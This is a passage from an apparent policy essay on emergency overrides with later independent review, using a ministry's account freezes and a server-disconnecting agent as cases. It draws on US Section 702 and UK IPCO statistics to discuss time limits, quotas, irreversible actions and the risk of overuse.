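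The commissioners can see before they sign that the approval allows at most 60 disconnections of 30 minutes each, or 30 machine-hours in total. If the attack lasts longer than 30 minutes, the agent must use another of the 60 disconnections or get a new signature.

Broad terms would give the operator much more discretion. Under Section 702 of the American foreign intelligence law, the court reviews the government's categories of information and its procedures once a year, and the agencies then choose the individual targets. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, estimates 349,823 such targets in 2025. Court orders based on evidence about particular targets covered about 606. The comparison is imperfect, because Section 702 applies only to foreigners abroad, but it shows how many decisions a yearly approval can leave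 to the operator.

For freezes, the ministry should have to try the rota first, then the single duty commissioner, and authorise itself only if both fail. This sequence prevents an official from using the most convenient override when a judge is available.

### From 02:00 to 14:00

Suppose the agent detects the €50,000 leaving account 6034 early on a Saturday.

1. **01:45.** The agent drafts a request. The commissioners' office rings the duty commissioner and then two colleagues, and nobody answers.
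2. **02:00.** The ministry's duty official signs an emergency order with brief reasons. The gate checks the official's key, the monthly quota and the account's history. It also requires the office's automatic system to confirm the failed calls. It then posts a sealed entry to the log, blocks large payments and sets the freeze to lapse at 14:00.
3. **02:01.** The gate notifies the commissioners' office and an outside inspector directly. The ministry cannot delay or edit this notice.
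4. **08:00.** The ministry's deadline for sending the full evidence passes. If the office has not confirmed by now that the file arrived, the gate lifts the freeze.
5. **09:00.** Three commissioners start reading the file.
6. **11:30.** If they approve, their order replaces the emergency one, and its 30 days run from 02:00. If they refuse, the gate lifts the freeze at once and the bank releases the blocked payments.
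7. **14:00.** If they have not decided, the freeze lapses. The gate will not accept another emergency order for this account for 30 days.

If the commissioners refuse at 11:30, the account holder will have lost the use of the money for nine and a half hours. The bank should then tell the account holder what happened, and the ministry should pay a fixed sum for the inconvenience without waiting for a lawsuit.

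The surveillance statutes would allow much longer. If officials acted at 02:00 on the same Saturday, a British commissioner would have until the end of Wednesday, 118 hours later, to decide. An American officer in a criminal case would have until 02:00 on Monday to apply. In a foreign intelligence case, the deadline would be 02:00 the following Saturday. A shorter limit makes sense for a freeze because it harms the account holder from the first hour, and the commissioners have only one account to consider.

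The 14:00 limit also requires the office to have weekend staff. Without them, every genuine emergency freeze from Friday night will lapse on Saturday and the suspects will empty their accounts. The ministry would then have good grounds for demanding a limit of several days, so Parliament has to pay for weekend reviewers if it wants to keep the short one.

### Actions that no review can undo

Later review works well only when a refusal can put things back as they were.

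| Emergency action | What a refusal can restore | Suitable override |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a large transfer | Nearly everything, because the bank can send it later | Self-authorisation for a few hours |
| Freeze a whole account | The money, though not a missed flight or a broken contract | Self-authorisation for 12 hours at most |
| Disconnect a server | The connection, but not the lost hours | Narrow advance approval |
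| Search travel records | Nothing, because officials already know the answer | Only for an immediate threat to life |
| Delete evidence, or use lethal force | Nothing | None that relies on later review |

Timing matters as well as the type of action, because a freeze that is easy to remedy at a quiet time can do lasting harm just before an election.

American law tries to remedy an improper wiretap by restricting how officials can use the results. In a criminal case, the defendant can ask the court to exclude the recording and any evidence derived from it. Exclusion removes much of the wiretap's value if its purpose was a conviction. It is less effective if an official wanted to learn who had leaked a document, because the official still knows the name. The official can also look for the same fact elsewhere and claim to have learned it there, which is hard to disprove.

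A better remedy is to replace an irreversible action with a reversible first step, which gives a judge time to decide about the rest. The bank can delay a transfer instead of handing the money to the state. An airline can preserve records it was about to delete without showing them to anyone. The grid agent can disconnect an infected machine and leave its contents intact for investigators.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If someone has kidnapped a child, travel records may show which ferry they took, and the child could die if the search waits until morning. Such cases are not rare. IPCO counted 54,303 British communications data authorisations for preventing death or injury in 2024, about 16 per cent of the total. Most would not have needed an override, but they show that parliament could not sensibly ban emergency searches.

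It could allow a search without the commissioners' signatures when an identified person is in immediate danger, and limit the answer to that person and the suspected kidnapper. American foreign intelligence law makes a similar exception for information already collected. If a judge refuses to approve an emergency wiretap, officials may still use what it revealed about an American if it indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General agrees.

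An override with later review is hardest to defend for lethal force, because the commissioners could reject a strike the next morning but could not undo the deaths. If soldiers need an AI system to respond to an attack within seconds, an independent authority should approve the conditions for that response in advance, with limits on the place, the target and the duration.

### Will the override become the normal route?

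Critics of any override can argue that officials under pressure will use the fastest route available, so the override will gradually become the usual route. IPCO's records of requests for communications data, such as who called whom, give them some support. Officials can mark a request "Priority 2" if they need an answer within six working hours. The share of requests with this label more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 per cent. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the label, and the extra urgent work delayed routine requests.

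The label only moved a request up the queue, and an independent official still had to approve it. If officials overused a label that saved them a few days, they would be even more tempted to overuse an override that let them act without waiting.

Time limits can also grow, and a gate that enforces a 12-hour limit cannot prevent parliament from changing it to a week. The American foreign intelligence route originally allowed 24 hours, which Congress extended to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. In 2020, temporary British regulations extended the commissioners' deadline from the third working day to the ninth. There may have been good reasons for each extension.

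Other evidence suggests that overuse is not inevitable. In 2024, British police authorised 203 operations to place listening devices in homes or cars or watch people inside them, and only nine were urgent. Of 1,187 police authorisations for informants, seven (0.6 per cent) were urgent. The urgent share for hacking warrants was about 30 times that. The time a judge takes can't fully explain these differences. Directed surveillance, such as following someone in the street, doesn't need a judge's approval, yet 8.6 per cent of its authorisations were urgent, the same share as for interception.

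The figure for the FBI is even lower. Its staff need a lawyer's approval before running a batch of searches on data collected under Section 702, except in an emergency. ODNI reports 3,486 approved searches of this kind in the year to November 2025, and none that used the emergency exception. This is weak evidence about an outside commissioner, because the lawyer works for the FBI and is probably easier to reach than a judge. But it does suggest that officials may not use an override when the ordinary route works well enough.

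A monthly quota would let the gate itself limit overuse of the override. If the ministry makes 1,000 freezes a year and uses its override in the same proportion of cases as British agencies use urgent interception warrants, it will make 86 emergency freezes a year. A quota of four a month would cap the number at 48. If genuine emergencies come at random and average two a month, they will exceed that quota in about one month out of 19. They would exceed a quota of six about once in 18 years.

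Real emergencies tend to cluster, however. A terrorist attack might require 40 freezes in one night, so the commissioners need a way to quickly raise the quota to a new limit until a set date. Unused freezes should not carry over to the next month, or the ministry could save them for an election.

Extra work and scrutiny can also limit how often officials use an override. A 2024 law tightened the rules for FBI staff who search Section 702 data for information about Americans. They must give written reasons and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits every search. The number of search terms fell from 57,094 in the year to November 2023 to 5,518 the following year, a drop of 90 per cent, then rose to 7,413 the year after. ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to caution among staff. The figures don't show how many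 of the abandoned searches would have been justified, so the extra work and scrutiny may also deter officials from using an override in real emergencies.

At the ministry, the official who signs a freeze should face the consequences if it is refused. Paying compensation from public money will not deter that official much, but having to explain the freeze to the commissioners in person might. A refused freeze should also count towards the monthly quota.

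Disclosure should happen automatically, because reports that depend on the people under scrutiny are often late or missing. The U.S. Courts had no matching data from prosecutors for 329 of the wiretaps that American judges reported in 2025, nearly a fifth of the total. Some prosecutors may have held back reports to protect investigations. The gate can add every emergency freeze to a public total within a minute, without anyone deciding whether to report it. It can also reveal the details to the account holder on a fixed date unless a judge postpones that date.

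Outside attention appears to have helped with the Priority 2 requests. After IPCO raised the problem with the authorities and police chiefs, the share fell to 18 per cent by November 2024. Urgent requests handled through its main system fell from about 6,300 in April to 4,700 in November, although total requests rose.

None of these measures fully protects against a ministry that uses the override rarely but for the wrong purpose. A ministry could make only four emergency freezes a month, few enough to look restrained in the annual statistics, and use all four against an opposition party's largest donors on the last Friday before an election. Parliament could exclude the accounts of parties, candidates and news organisations from the override, but it could not realistically list every donor. The commissioners would learn of all four freezes within a minute, but they could lift them the same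 day only if they were at work.
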